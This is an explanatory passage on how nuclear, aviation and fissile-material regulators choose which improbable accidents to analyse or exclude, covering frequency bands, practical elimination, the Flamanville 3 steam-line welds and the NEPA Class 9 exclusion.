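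In the final report the team conceded that there was "no way of proving" that it had considered every important accident. It argued that a large release needs melted fuel, so an analyst can work backwards from the few ways fuel can melt instead of trying to imagine every mishap. This argument is a better defence than pointing to a long list, but it does not help estimate the frequencies. An analyst can know that cooling must fail before the fuel melts and still miss one of the reasons cooling fails.

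In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis reported to the NRC on the finished study. It endorsed event trees and fault trees and wanted the NRC to use them more widely. But it could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, and it concluded that the team had greatly understated the uncertainty, which the study gave as a factor of five either way for the probabilities of nuclear accidents. Lewis's group also criticised the data, the statistics and the treatment of common causes, found the report very hard to follow, and said its executive summary described the contents poorly. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary.

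The review gave more reason to doubt the totals than the method. If every frequency in a study is ten times too low, the total is badly wrong, but the ranking of the accidents is unchanged, and an engineer can still see which pump to improve first. The same error is more serious for a regulator that uses frequency to decide whether to include an accident in the analysis at all, because it can put the accident on the wrong side of the cutoff.

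### Frequency bands for reactors

The American rules built around the large pipe break suit reactors cooled by ordinary water. Companies that wanted to build other kinds needed another way to choose accidents, and in 2019 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, wrote NEI 18-04. The NRC accepts this method, with clarifications, for reactors not cooled by ordinary water. NEI 18-04 sorts event sequences by their mean frequency. An event sequence is an initiating event together with everything that fails or works afterwards.

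| Class in NEI 18-04 | Mean frequency for a plant | Dose target at the site boundary | Closest class in the NRC's Part 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anticipated operational occurrence | At least 1 in 100 a year | At most 1 rem | Anticipated: expected at least once in the plant's life |
| Design basis event | From 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 a year | From 25 rem at the rare end to 1 rem at the frequent end | Unlikely: not expected in the plant's life, "infrequent rather than rare" |
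| Beyond-design-basis event | From 1 in 2 million to 1 in 10,000 a year | From 750 rem at the rare end to 25 rem at the frequent end | Very unlikely: not expected in the plant's life, and rare |

The dose targets descend from Farmer's curve. Across the bottom band, the target rises by a factor of 30 while the frequency falls by a factor of 200, close to the factor of about 160 that Farmer's slope would require. The 750 rem target is a point on a line for comparing accidents, not a safe dose, since it would kill most people who received it.

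NEI 18-04 requires the applicant to test an accident sequence against the requirements of two classes if the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles of its estimated frequency crosses the border between them. Suppose a sequence has a median frequency of 6 in 100,000 a year and a 95th percentile ten times higher. The median alone would put it in the beyond-design-basis class, but its mean is about 1.6 in 10,000, which makes it a design basis event. Because the range extends below 1 in 10,000, the applicant must also test it as a beyond-design-basis event. A sequence falls outside the classes only if even its 95th percentile is below 1 in 2 million a year. The applicant still keeps such a sequence in the risk assessment and checks for "cliff edges", where a slightly worse event would cause much greater harm.

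In the pipe-break example, the accident in which both systems fail has a frequency of 1 in 10 million, which is below the bottom band. If the shared switchboard causes half of the cooling failures, the frequency rises to 1 in 1.8 million and the accident enters the bottom band. Analysts will therefore give the worst accident on the tree its own place in the safety analysis only if somebody has noticed how the switchboard is wired.

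### Part 53 and the return of "credible"

In March 2026 the NRC published *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), a new set of licensing rules in the Code of Federal Regulations that applicants may use for any type of power reactor. The rules, usually called Part 53, define their three classes in words, as the table shows. An applicant must carry out a probabilistic risk assessment or another systematic study of risk, use it to help choose the accidents, and update it at least every five years. The applicant also proposes measures of the plant's overall risk and limits for them, which the NRC must find acceptable.

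In Part 53, the NRC added frequency classes but kept the older method of analysing a fixed case. The applicant must still choose one or more design basis accidents and show, using pessimistic assumptions and relying only on equipment in the highest safety class, that a person at the edge of the site would receive no more than 25 rem in any two hours. Part 53 also requires defence in depth, meaning independent layers of protection that make up for uncertainty in the analysis. For accidents other than the design basis accidents, an applicant may not rely solely on one feature or one human action, "no matter how robust".

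Defining the classes in words avoids false precision at their borders, but it causes some of the same trouble as "credible", because an applicant and a regulator can disagree about when "infrequent" becomes "rare". The NRC is moving toward numbers in its older licensing rules. A presidential order of May 2025 directed it to adopt "determinate and data-backed thresholds" so that safety assessments would focus on "credible, realistic risks". The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a proposal published in July 2026, would sort accidents by the frequency of the initiating event alone and leave the numbers to a separate guide. The NRC explains that sorting by the frequency of whole sequences would usually require a full risk assessment, which some applicants under the older rules don't have to produce.

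The choice between initiating events and sequences matters a good deal. If a regulator sorts by initiating event, the pipe break counts as a 1-in-10,000 event whatever happens afterwards, so an applicant can't remove it by claiming that the pumps almost never fail. The weakness lies with rare initiating events that lead straight to a disaster. The NRC's *Executive Order 14300* (2026), a set of slides from a public meeting in August, outlines three levels of treatment:

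- traditional pessimistic methods;
- realistic assumptions, with all equipment working unless the initiating event itself disables it, plus a check on the main uncertainties and cliff edges;
- no treatment at all, unless a regulation specifically requires the event to be evaluated.

The levels presumably apply in falling order of frequency. At the middle level, the analyst of the two tanks would not have to assume an unrelated breakdown in addition to a sinking slab. The lowest level brings back the category of "incredible" accidents, now defined numerically. The NRC expected to issue the final rule in December 2026. The rule would still require applicants to assume a substantial release of radioactive material in a separate calculation, much as TID-14844 did.

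Draft siting guidance from the NRC applies a similar scale to equipment. The more harm a part's failure would cause, the rarer the earthquake or flood it would have to withstand.

### The British thresholds

The ONR also starts from the initiating fault. Its threshold of about 1 in 100,000 a year covers only faults inside the plant. For natural hazards such as floods and earthquakes, the threshold is 1 in 10,000 a year, and the duty holder must estimate the size of such an event pessimistically. The thresholds probably differ because there is too little evidence to estimate rarer natural hazards, since few places have flood records covering even a few hundred years.

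Within the design basis, the ONR's 2014 principles set lower dose levels for more frequent faults. For people off the site, the level is 100 millisieverts (10 rem) for a fault expected less than once in 10,000 years, 10 millisieverts for one expected between once in 1,000 and once in 10,000 years, and 1 millisievert for anything more frequent. These levels divide Farmer's curve into steps, which are easier to apply than a slope, but a small change in a frequency estimate near a boundary can change the permitted dose tenfold.

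The duty to reduce risk still covers faults below the thresholds. For some very severe accidents, regulators also want a demonstration, called practical elimination, that the accident is either physically impossible or, with high confidence, extremely unlikely.

### One in a billion flight hours

Regulators in Europe and the United States require catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems, normally those that would destroy the aircraft and kill many people, to be "extremely improbable". In their guidance, this means a probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour. In addition, no single fault may cause such a failure, however improbable that fault is.

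The number came from accident records. Airliners had been suffering about one serious accident per million flight hours, and problems with aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which left 1 in 10 million per flight hour for all system failures together. They assumed, admittedly arbitrarily, that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, and shared the allowance equally:

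0.0000001 ÷ 100 = 0.000000001

Manufacturers cannot show by testing that an aircraft meets this standard. A fleet of 1,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would have to operate for about 1,000 years without the failure to demonstrate with 95 per cent confidence that its rate is no more than one in a billion per flight hour. Manufacturers instead calculate the rate from the failure rates of parts, assuming that certain failures are independent and that pilots will respond in certain ways. The assumptions about pilots proved badly wrong in the Boeing 737 MAX accidents.

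The ban on single faults limits the harm that a bad estimate can do. Even if a manufacturer calculates that a bolt breaks only once in ten billion hours, the aircraft may not depend on that bolt alone. Part 53 bars reliance on one feature "no matter how robust" for the same reason. Neither these rules nor the single-failure criterion for reactors protects against a common cause that nobody has recognised.

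### Missing accidents and divided accidents

An accident missing from the list, like the gas cloud at the chemical works, is not counted in the total frequency. The NRC has found such gaps after licensing plants. It wrote special rules for the loss of all alternating-current power at a plant, and for a reactor that fails to shut down automatically, because operating experience and risk studies had shown that these events mattered.

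Deliberate acts are even harder to judge by frequency. An attacker can choose a moment when the pumps are out of service, so multiplying independent failure rates gives a meaningless answer. Part 53 excludes some of these acts regardless of their likelihood. A plant's owner need not provide design features specifically to protect against attacks by an enemy of the United States.

Frequency cut-offs also make it easy to drop an accident by splitting it into rarer cases, which the ONR's draft principles forbid. Suppose a regulator lets applicants drop any accident below 1 in 10 million a year, and an analyst estimates that a large pipe with 20 similar welds will have a weld failure once in a million years. If the analyst lists the welds separately, each comes out at 1 in 20 million a year and the analyst may drop them all, although their total is ten times the cut-off. This can happen without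 dishonesty, since a more careful study distinguishes more cases. The effect also grows with the size of the study. If an analyst drops 1,000 unrelated accident paths, each just below 1 in 10 million a year, they add up to nearly 1 in 10,000 a year, about twice the Reactor Safety Study's total meltdown frequency.

The simplest remedy is to group similar accidents before applying the cut-off. NEI 18-04 applies its bands to families of sequences that challenge the plant and end in similar ways, so the 20 welds would count as one family at 1 in a million. In its 2026 guide, the NRC recommends grouping events by how the plant responds and then analysing one or more bounding cases for each group. It also wants applicants who don't use NEI 18-04 to assign every sequence to a class and eliminate none, which removes most of the advantage of splitting one accident into many.

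Grouping can be unfair to the applicant. Suppose one weld in a family of 20 sits next to the control room and its failure would kill ten people, while a failure of any of the other 19 would only flood a basement. Treating every weld like the worst one overstates the chance of ten deaths twentyfold, so the analyst has a good reason to separate that weld. A sensible test is whether the plant would behave differently if that weld failed rather than one of the others; a separate name or part number shouldn't be enough.

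A limit on the total is harder to evade, because dividing an accident doesn't change the sum. NEI 18-04 has such limits alongside its bands, including one on the average risk of prompt death for people living within a mile of the plant. Summed over all the accidents analysed, that risk must not exceed 5 in 10 million a year. Limiting the total also answers the objection that a hundred accidents could each pass on Farmer's graph. But the total has to include the accidents the analyst dropped from detailed study, or at least an upper estimate of their risk. The aviation limit doesn't include a sum. A manufacturer with 300 possible catastrophic failures, each at exactly one in a billion, would meet the limit for every failure, but the total would be three times the original overall allowance.

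Grouping accidents and calculating a total both miss any accident that nobody listed. To find such accidents, the NRC recommends that a team of at least three people begin with "a blank sheet of paper" and compare its results with existing lists only afterwards. People who start from an old list tend to ask which entries apply to the new plant and forget to ask what is missing. The NRC's guide then calls for an independent review of the initiating events, the sequences and the final selection.

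Outside reviewers can find omissions, as the AEC staff did with earthquakes in 1974. They are most useful when they make their own list of accidents before reading the applicant's, since otherwise they may only check the entries already there. The NRC does not require outside experts to review an applicant's risk assessment before the application is submitted, and it accepts the applicant's own evaluation of the assessment's technical adequacy as an alternative.

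## When may an implausible configuration be left out?

An applicant doesn't have to design against every scenario it finds. It may argue that a scenario, or the configuration it depends on, is too implausible to analyse. It can argue this on four grounds, each of which needs different evidence.

| Ground | What the applicant must show | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Physical impossibility | The laws of nature or the fixed dimensions of the plant rule the case out | Someone alters the plant, or an assumption about its materials is wrong |
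| Frequency below the cut-off | A sound estimate for the whole family of similar accidents, including its uncertainty | The analyst treats linked failures as independent, or splits the family |
| An engineered feature that prevents the configuration | The builder made the feature as designed, and it will still work when needed | Bad manufacture, wear, or an event that starts the accident and also disables the feature |
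| Coverage by a bounding case | The analysed case is at least as bad in every way that matters | The omitted case does its harm by a different route |

An operator could use any of these grounds to exclude a double spill from the two tanks on one slab. Draining and scrapping the second tank makes a double spill impossible. If the operator instead calculates that both tanks will fail together once in a million years, the exclusion depends on the assumption that they fail independently. Moving one tank to its own foundation removes the known link between them, but someone has to check the new foundation. Enlarging the basin to hold the contents of both tanks prevents them from overflowing it, whatever causes the spill, including causes nobody has thought of. But if the tanks hold different liquids that give off a poisonous gas when mixed, the larger basin could make the accident worse by collecting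 them in one place.

### Flooded packages and the word "credible"

Anyone who ships fissile material, mainly enriched uranium and plutonium, has to prevent a chain reaction inside the package. Each atom that splits releases neutrons, which can split more atoms. Engineers track this with k, the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the previous one. After ten generations, 1,000 neutrons become about 600 if k is 0.95 and about 1,630 if k is 1.05. When k is below 1, the reaction dies out and the material is called subcritical.

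A compact shape raises k because fewer neutrons escape through the surface. Water mixed with the material usually raises it too, because water slows neutrons (moderation) and slow neutrons split uranium-235 more readily. Water around the material reflects escaping neutrons back in. Flooding can therefore make a package dangerous even if it is safe when dry.

Under 10 CFR 71.55, *General requirements for fissile material packages*, a designer must assume that water leaks into the package, or that liquid contents leak out, and show that the material would still be subcritical. The designer must assume three pessimistic conditions at once: the material is in its "most reactive credible configuration", water is mixed in "to the most reactive credible extent", and water closely surrounds the containment on every side.

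"Credible" has a narrower meaning here than in "maximum credible accident". The rule requires applicants to assume that water leaks in, so they can't exclude water by pointing out that the route crosses a desert or that their seals have never failed. "Credible" excludes arrangements that are inconsistent with the material's chemical and physical form. An applicant shipping ceramic fuel pellets, for example, doesn't have to consider a sphere of pure metal, even though it would be more reactive. Uranium powder can settle into almost any shape, so its shipper has far more arrangements to consider. The analyst also has to vary the amount of water to find the most reactive case, because beyond a certain point extra water absorbs so many neutrons that it lowers reactivity.

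The designer must repeat the exercise for a package that has been through a set of accident tests, including a drop and a fire. The configuration must also be consistent with the damage, so the tests provide some evidence of what is credible. But if a drop bends the frame that holds a bundle of fuel rods, the designer and the regulator can still disagree about how far apart the rods might spread in a worse drop, or in one at another angle.

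The NRC may approve an exception to the bounding case of a flooded package if the package has special design features. These features must ensure that no single packaging error would let the package leak, and the shipper must take measures before each shipment to make sure that it does not leak. The applicant no longer has to show that the contents are safe in water, but it has to show that the seals are good and that people will close them properly every time.

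Uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants process, has its own exception if the uranium is enriched to no more than 5 per cent. The valve must stay leaktight through the accident tests and touch the rest of the packaging only where it was originally attached. The rule also requires quality control in manufacture, maintenance and repair, and a test of each package's closure before shipment. Neither exception depends on how likely a flood is.

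Packages that travel by air face further tests, including an impact at 90 metres a second and a fire lasting an hour. The designer doesn't have to assume that water gets in during these tests, but may rely on special leak-proof features only if they still keep water out after the tests and a subsequent immersion.

### Two unlikely changes at once

Factories that process fissile material follow a related rule, the double-contingency principle. Designers should arrange each process so that an accidental chain reaction would require at least two unlikely, independent and concurrent changes in conditions. In effect, a designer must protect against any single unlikely change but may leave out accidents that require two such changes.

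Suppose that 800 grams of uranium-235 could sustain a chain reaction in the worst shape with the worst amount of water, and a factory limits each batch to 350 grams. A vessel will contain 700 grams if a worker loads it twice by mistake, or if the scale shows half the true weight. Either mistake alone is safe, but together they put 1,400 grams in the vessel. The factory need not guard against this combination if both mistakes are unlikely and neither makes the other more likely. But if a power cut can reset the scale and erase the record of the first batch, one event can cause both mistakes, and the process no longer meets the principle.

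The principle can be applied without calculating a frequency, which is useful where records are sparse, but it limits the risk only loosely. Two independent mistakes that each have a 1 in 100 chance of being present coincide 1 time in 10,000, and two with a 1 in 1,000 chance coincide 1 time in a million. An engineer could call the mistakes in either pair "unlikely". The principle also shares a weakness with the single-failure criterion for reactors, because a designer who hasn't noticed a common cause will count one change as two.

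### Practical elimination

Some reactor accidents would be so fast and violent that no containment could be relied on to hold them. For example, hydrogen might detonate after the core melts, or the core's power might surge within moments. *The “practical elimination” approach of accident situations for water-cooled nuclear power reactors* (2020), by IRSN, then the French nuclear regulator's technical adviser, explains how European regulators came to treat these cases. After the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, regulators wanted new reactors to limit the consequences even of a melted core. Nobody could find a realistic way to do this for the most violent cases, so designers had to prevent them instead. Strict elimination was impossible to prove for most of them, and in 1993 the safety objectives for future pressurised water reactors introduced the phrase "practically eliminated".

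In its safety guide SSG-88, the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, now recognises two ways to achieve practical elimination. The designer should preferably show that the accident is physically impossible. Failing that, the designer must show with a high level of confidence that it is extremely unlikely. The agency reserves practical elimination for accidents whose consequences no reasonably practicable measure could limit, and does not accept it as a substitute for a containment or an emergency plan.

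WENRA's *Safety of new NPP designs* (2013), a study by an association of European nuclear regulators, gives a simple example of physical impossibility. A crane at ground level that can lift a load only 5 metres can't drop it 10 metres. IRSN gives an example that is more useful in a real reactor. Boron dissolved in the cooling water absorbs neutrons, so a large slug of water without boron could cause a power surge if it reached the core. If the tanks connected to the cooling system are too small to hold a dangerous slug, the surge can't start that way.

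Neither IRSN nor the IAEA lets a designer base a claim of impossibility on active components, such as pumps and automatic valves, because these can always fail. The IAEA also rules out reliance on operators. IRSN does accept "passive static equipment that cannot fail", such as a structure that stops a falling load from breaking open the pool for used fuel. This stretches the idea of impossibility, since concrete cracks and builders make mistakes. Such a structure seems closer to an engineered feature that is considered very reliable. WENRA seems aware of the problem. It warns that some of these claims depend on assumptions about inspection and testing, and wants designers to state and address those assumptions.

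Most cases need the second route. IRSN expects enough lines of defence, each robust, independent of the others and able to withstand human error and severe outside hazards. Regulators can still treat an accident as practically eliminated when its prevention partly depends on an operator noticing a problem and responding correctly. At Flamanville 3, a French reactor, operators have to open valves by hand to lower the pressure in the cooling system if the core begins to melt, because a melt at high pressure could break the containment. The safety case can rely on this action only if the operators have clear information, reliable instruments and enough time.

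WENRA's *Practical Elimination Applied to New NPP designs* reports that all its member countries use the term "practical elimination" for accidents in which the containment fails early, but only some use it when the containment fails late. IRSN would use it only for early failures. In a slow accident the operators have time to act, so IRSN wants the applicant to provide equipment that limits the release.

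### Can a probability be enough?

An applicant might argue that a violent accident can be left out because it would happen only once in 10 million years. IRSN quotes guidelines adopted by French and German experts in 2000 as calling practical elimination "a matter of judgement" and rejecting any general probability cut-off as proof of it. But the guidelines also let designers use "deterministic and/or probabilistic considerations", so a designer could have read them as accepting probability alone as the argument for excluding a particular accident. WENRA's 2013 wording rejects a claim based "solely" on a general cut-off. The IAEA's guide leaves less room for a purely probabilistic argument, because it says that the demonstration cannot be approached "only by probabilistic means". Joint Project (2023), a paper on consulting neighbouring countries about nuclear projects, likewise says that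 meeting a cut-off is not enough.

The best argument for a numerical cut-off is that "extremely unlikely" has no fixed meaning without one. Applicants can't tell when they have done enough, and different assessors can reach different conclusions about similar designs. American practice gives numbers more weight. NEI 18-04, for example, uses a frequency cut-off to decide which accident sequences fall outside its classes. A frequency estimate was also central to the dispute over aircraft crashes at the proposed Private Fuel Storage site in Utah. American environmental law has a separate test for accidents that are "remote and speculative".

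The objection is that a very small number is mostly a claim that the analysis contains no mistake. Suppose the calculated frequency is 1 in 10 million a year, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the analyst missed a common cause, in which case the true frequency is 1 in 1,000 a year. The frequency the regulator should expect is

(0.999 × 0.0000001) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.0000011

or about 11 times the calculated figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. If the analyst improves the pumps until the calculated figure falls to 1 in a billion, the expected frequency barely moves. What would help is an independent check for the missing common cause, or a barrier that works even if the analyst has missed it.

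This is a good reason to side with the IAEA and WENRA. Numerical estimates are still useful under their position. IRSN values risk assessments for finding combinations of failures that engineers overlooked, but urges caution about the totals. The IAEA wants the designer to add up the frequencies of all the eliminated accidents and compare the sum with any target for large or early releases. WENRA adds that a very low probability doesn't excuse the designer from reducing the risk further where that is reasonably practicable. Both bodies accept the drawback that a designer can meet every numerical target and still have to do more.

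### The vessel and the pipes

The steel vessel around a reactor core is the hardest case because it has no backup. If it bursts, the cooling water escapes, the core may be damaged at once and the containment may fail early. Regulators therefore leave a burst vessel out of the accidents the plant must survive, but ask for exceptional evidence that the vessel won't burst.

Operating history alone can't show that a burst reactor vessel is rare enough to leave out. By the rule of thumb for failure-free records, even 20,000 reactor-years without a burst would exclude, with 95 per cent confidence, only rates above about 1 in 6,700 a year. The IAEA instead wants the designer to establish quality at every stage, from design and manufacture to periodic tests in service, so that no defect can develop and cause the vessel to fail. Part of this case compares the smallest crack inspectors can reliably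 find with the largest the vessel would survive. If those cracks are 5 and 50 millimetres deep, the margin is tenfold. The margin shrinks if the steel becomes more brittle than expected or the inspectors are less reliable than they believe.

In Britain this claim is traditionally called "incredibility of failure", and the designers of the Sizewell B reactor made it for the pressure vessel. The name overstates the claim, because steel can always break. ONR's requirement is more testable. It asks for evidence that the part is as free of defects as possible and can tolerate any that remain. WENRA cites the cases made for excluding vessel failure as good examples of the detail it wants when a single event could lead directly to a severe accident.

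Pipes are different because an engineer can protect a plant against a broken pipe, so excluding the break is a choice. The usual argument for excluding it in the United States is called leak-before-break. Tough steel tends to crack slowly, so a crack should grow through the pipe wall and leak before it is long enough to break the pipe. Suppose the plant's instruments can detect a leak of 4 litres a minute. The analyst might assume a crack that leaks at 40 litres a minute and show that even a crack twice as long would not break the pipe during the worst earthquake the plant is designed for. The operators would then have time to notice the leak and shut the reactor down. The argument fails if corrosion weakens the pipe most of the way round before any water gets out, or if a sudden pressure surge can break the pipe without warning.

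General Design Criterion 4, part of the American design requirements, gives this argument a limited effect. If the NRC approves an analysis showing that the probability of a rupture is "extremely low", the designer may exclude the rupture's "dynamic effects", such as the pipe whipping about or a jet of steam hitting nearby equipment, and leave out the heavy steel restraints that would hold the broken ends. But the emergency cooling must still cope with the double-ended rupture of the largest pipe. This apparent inconsistency keeps some protection in place if the analysis of the pipe is wrong.

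In France, the state-owned electricity company EDF used an approach called break preclusion for some of the steam pipes at Flamanville 3. In this approach, the designer makes a break so improbable that the plant needs no measures for dealing with its consequences. *Deviations affecting the welds on the main steam lines* (2019), a technical notice from ASN, the French regulator at the time, describes three levels of defence for pressure equipment: good design and manufacture, inspection, and provisions for surviving a break. Break preclusion removes the third level, so the first two have to be much stronger. There is no technical alternative for the reactor vessel, but EDF chose to use break preclusion for the steam pipes.

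### The welds at Flamanville 3

Four main steam lines at Flamanville 3 carry steam from the steam generators towards the turbine. Each line passes through both walls of the double containment and has two welds between the walls. These eight welds are very hard to reach.

EDF and the manufacturer, Framatome, promised that these welds would be tougher than the industry's normal code required, although French regulations did not demand this. ASN noted that builders had met equivalent requirements at other reactors of the same type abroad, and had done so easily at the last French reactors of the previous generation. But Framatome never passed the stricter requirements on to the supplier making the pipes, and the supplier followed the normal code.

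The supplier did not fully meet the ordinary code either. ASN listed an unsuitable filler metal, incomplete qualification of the welding procedure, and errors in acceptance tests that made the metal look stronger than it was. Manufacturers normally measure weld strength by breaking sample welds made under the same conditions as the real ones. At Flamanville the supplier made the samples late and under different conditions. Later tests on samples and full-size replicas gave widely varying toughness values. All the values ASN reported were below the break preclusion requirement, and some were below the ordinary code requirement. The metal also became brittle with age, and nobody could satisfactorily explain how.

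In December 2018 EDF proposed to leave the welds as they were and use a special test programme to show that they would hold. ASN's expert committee reviewed the proposal in April 2019. According to ASN's *Flamanville EPR reactor* (2019), the committee said EDF should either repair the welds or give up break preclusion and modify the reactor so that its safety case covered a break. EDF replied in June that the second option was not technically feasible. It asked to start the reactor in 2020 and repair the welds in 2024. Its reasons, given in EDF's *The Group, its strategy and activities*, were that it had demonstrated the integrity of the pipes and that starting up posed no safety risk.

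The regulator, ASN, rejected this in a letter of 19 June (*Flamanville 3 EPR reactor*, 2019). It wrote that a break could no longer be considered highly improbable, given the number and nature of the defects. To run the reactor before repairing the welds, EDF would have to analyse a break at that location, which nobody had ever done. Steam would fill a confined space crossed by many pipes and electrical cables, and engineers would first have to develop methods for predicting the damage. The break might also damage the shut-off valve of the neighbouring steam generator, so EDF could not assume that the valve would close. Losing that much steam would cool the reactor quickly, which could raise its power and damage the fuel.

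The government's 2007 decree authorising the reactor included the break preclusion approach, so EDF would also have needed an amendment to start up without that approach. ASN concluded that repair before start-up remained the "baseline solution".

ASN reopened the question because EDF could no longer show that the welds were extremely unlikely to break. ASN did not claim that a break was imminent, and EDF may have been right that the pipes would have held for four years. But EDF had relied on the quality of the welds to justify not preparing for a break. Once that quality was in doubt, EDF could no longer justify the lack of protection. ASN also pointed out that EDF had given no reason why the years before the repair would be less dangerous than the years after it.

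In October 2019 EDF chose to repair the welds with remote-controlled robots working inside the pipes. EDF's *Flamanville EPR* (2019) raised the estimated construction cost by €1.5 billion to €12.4 billion, in 2015 euros and excluding interest, and put fuel loading at the end of 2022. The increase covers the effect on the whole project, not just the repair of the eight welds. BloombergQuint's *EDF Lifts Cost of French Nuclear Reactor* (2019) quotes an EDF executive's estimate that the fallback plan of removing the pipes would probably add another year and €400 million. EDF loaded the fuel in May 2024.

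If EDF had designed for a break from the start, the poor welds would still have been a serious problem, because they fell short of the ordinary code too. But EDF could have relied on a safety case that covered the break while it argued about repairs. An applicant that wants to exclude an accident should probably count the loss of this option as a disadvantage.

### Convenient exclusions and harmful precautions

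Critics can fairly say that applicants tend to find an accident implausible when protecting against it would be expensive. The French pools for used fuel are an example. IRSN acknowledges that designers could technically limit the release if fuel melted in a pool, but French designers put the pools outside the containment, partly because such accidents develop slowly and workers could intervene. The regulators accepted this, and the designers then had to treat melting in the pool as an accident to be practically eliminated. Under the IAEA's guide, practical elimination is for accidents that no reasonably practicable measure could mitigate. The designers' decision to put the pools outside the containment strongly influenced which measures were practicable.

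The opposite danger is that protecting against a nearly impossible accident makes more likely ones worse. The restraints that hold a broken pipe are the standard example. They are bulky, so inspectors have more trouble reaching the welds and spend longer in a radioactive area. If someone installs one with too little clearance, it can stop the pipe from expanding as it heats up, which puts more stress on the metal and can make a break slightly more likely. The NRC relied on such reasons when it relaxed General Design Criterion 4 in the 1980s.

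An article in Nuclear Engineering International makes a similar case for packages of fissile material, arguing that "realistic assumptions" serve transport safety best. Suppose a pessimistic assumption halves the amount of fuel a package may carry, so that a company needs 2,000 lorry trips instead of 1,000. If one trip in 100,000 causes a road death, the extra trips cause 0.01 deaths on average. Suppose the assumption also removes a 1 in a million chance, over the whole campaign, of a chain reaction that would kill ten people. That prevents 0.00001 deaths on average, a thousandth of the number caused by the extra trips.

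The calculation shows that the reply can be right, but it depends on the estimate of 1 in a million, the kind critics of exclusions distrust. If the true chance were 1 in 1,000, the two risks would be equal. The case against the restraints is stronger because it doesn't depend on such an estimate. Inspectors can measure how much longer their work takes with the restraints in place, and engineers can check whether the hot pipe has room to move. An applicant that says a precaution would do harm should be able to produce similar evidence. EDF could not have made this argument about the eight welds, since it had already told ASN that it could repair them before start-up.

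## Does environmental law require unlikely catastrophes to be examined?

The dispute at Flamanville was about whether a reactor was safe enough to start. In the United States, the agency that licenses a reactor must also study and disclose what could go wrong. Under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which Congress passed in 1969, a federal agency must write an environmental impact statement before any major action that would significantly affect the environment. The statement describes the harmful effects and compares alternatives. The agency must consider it but may still approve the project.

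The test for leaving an accident out of an environmental statement therefore differs from the safety test. An applicant has to build something that withstands any accident a safety rule covers, while an agency has to describe the accidents in an environmental statement and consider whether another site or design would reduce the harm. Suppose the regulator of the two tanks on one slab decides that a double spill is too unlikely to justify a larger basin. Under a law like NEPA, it might still have to tell the town how far the liquid would flow and compare the site with a more remote one.

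The safety and environmental analyses also use different assumptions. According to the NRC's *Generic Environmental Impact Statement for License Renewal of Nuclear Plants*, the safety analysis assumes weather so unfavourable that real doses would exceed the calculated ones only 5 per cent of the time. The environmental analysis uses a typical year of actual weather at the site and covers a range of releases, including those from severe accidents.

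### The exclusion of Class 9

For most of the 1970s, environmental statements left out severe accidents. In December 1971 the AEC proposed an annex to its licensing rules that sorted accidents into nine classes. *Accident Considerations Under NEPA*, Denton's draft paper for the NRC's commissioners, includes the annex's text as an attachment.

| Class | Accidents | What the applicant had to evaluate |
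|---|---|---|
| 1 | Trivial incidents | Nothing |
| 2 | Small releases outside the containment | The releases, as part of routine operation |
| 3 to 7 | Mainly failures of waste systems, leaking fuel, and mishaps in refuelling or handling used fuel | The consequences, under set assumptions |
| 8 | Design basis accidents from the safety analysis, such as a broken cooling pipe | The consequences, under more realistic assumptions than in the safety analysis |
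| 9 | Successive failures more severe than the design basis, such as a core melt that breaches the containment | Nothing |

The AEC conceded that a Class 9 accident could have severe consequences, but said its probability was so small that the environmental risk was extremely low. Applicants could also leave out a Class 8 accident if they showed that they had reduced its risk to the level of a Class 9 accident. The AEC never adopted the annex as a final rule, but its staff, and later the NRC's, followed it for more than eight years.

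Opponents challenged the exclusion when Duke Power applied to build two reactors about 17 miles from Charlotte, North Carolina. They stressed the size of the possible catastrophe and accused the AEC of looking only at its probability. In *Carolina Environmental Study Group v. U.S.* (1975), the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the construction licence. The judges said that risk depends on both size and probability, and that an event could be so improbable as to be "almost totally unworthy of consideration". They accepted the AEC's general discussion of Class 9 accidents as sufficient.

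The evidence for the low probability was thin. The court quoted an AEC report in which some experts refused to give a number, while the others gave estimates from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion a year for each large reactor. For 100 reactors, that range runs from one major accident in 1,000 years to one in 10 million years. But the opponents had not challenged the AEC's finding or its method, so the judges had no competing estimate to consider.

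Later in 1975 the NRC published the final Reactor Safety Study, which found that Class 9 accidents accounted for most of the total risk. The environmental statements had therefore been leaving out most of the risk. Even so, the D.C. Circuit (1979) called the exclusion "well settled" in a case about a Florida reactor. Denton reported that the staff spent about one working day on the accident section of each statement.

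The exclusion also affected work outside environmental statements. In *Radioactive Gaseous Effluent Source Terms for Postulated Accident Conditions*, Slagle, Chapman and colleagues (1978) calculated releases to help the NRC decide what range a plant's radiation monitors should cover. They used the nine classes but analysed only Classes 3 to 8, so a core melt might release more than a monitor chosen from their figures could measure.

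After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, Denton's staff considered four options:

- keep the annex;
- enlarge Class 8 to include accidents like Three Mile Island;
- abolish the classes and assess each plant's risk;
- write one general study for all plants.

The staff preferred to abolish the classes, although Denton warned that this might cast doubt on earlier decisions. The commission abolished them in June 1980. Tedesco (1981) enclosed the new policy in a letter to the Tennessee Valley Authority, *Class 9 Accident Analyses in the Hartsville 1*. The policy required environmental statements to cover accidents that melt the core, and to give about equal attention to the probability of a release and the probability of its consequences.

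The NRC's staff had already made an exception for a proposed floating power plant, because a molten core could fall into the water and do more harm than it would on land. They didn't think a meltdown was any more likely there. Low probability alone had therefore been a poor reason for excluding meltdowns. The commission still expected the new statements to reach much the same conclusions as the old ones, and it refused to reopen past decisions without special circumstances.

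### The worst-case rule

In 1978, by contrast, the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office that wrote the general NEPA regulations, required agencies to include a worst-case analysis if they went ahead without information that mattered to a decision. The rule applied when an agency could not obtain the information because the cost was exorbitant or the science did not exist. The agency also had to indicate how probable the worst case was. Under this rule, a federal appeals court in 1983 required the Army Corps of Engineers to analyse the loss of a supertanker's entire cargo in Galveston Bay, Texas.

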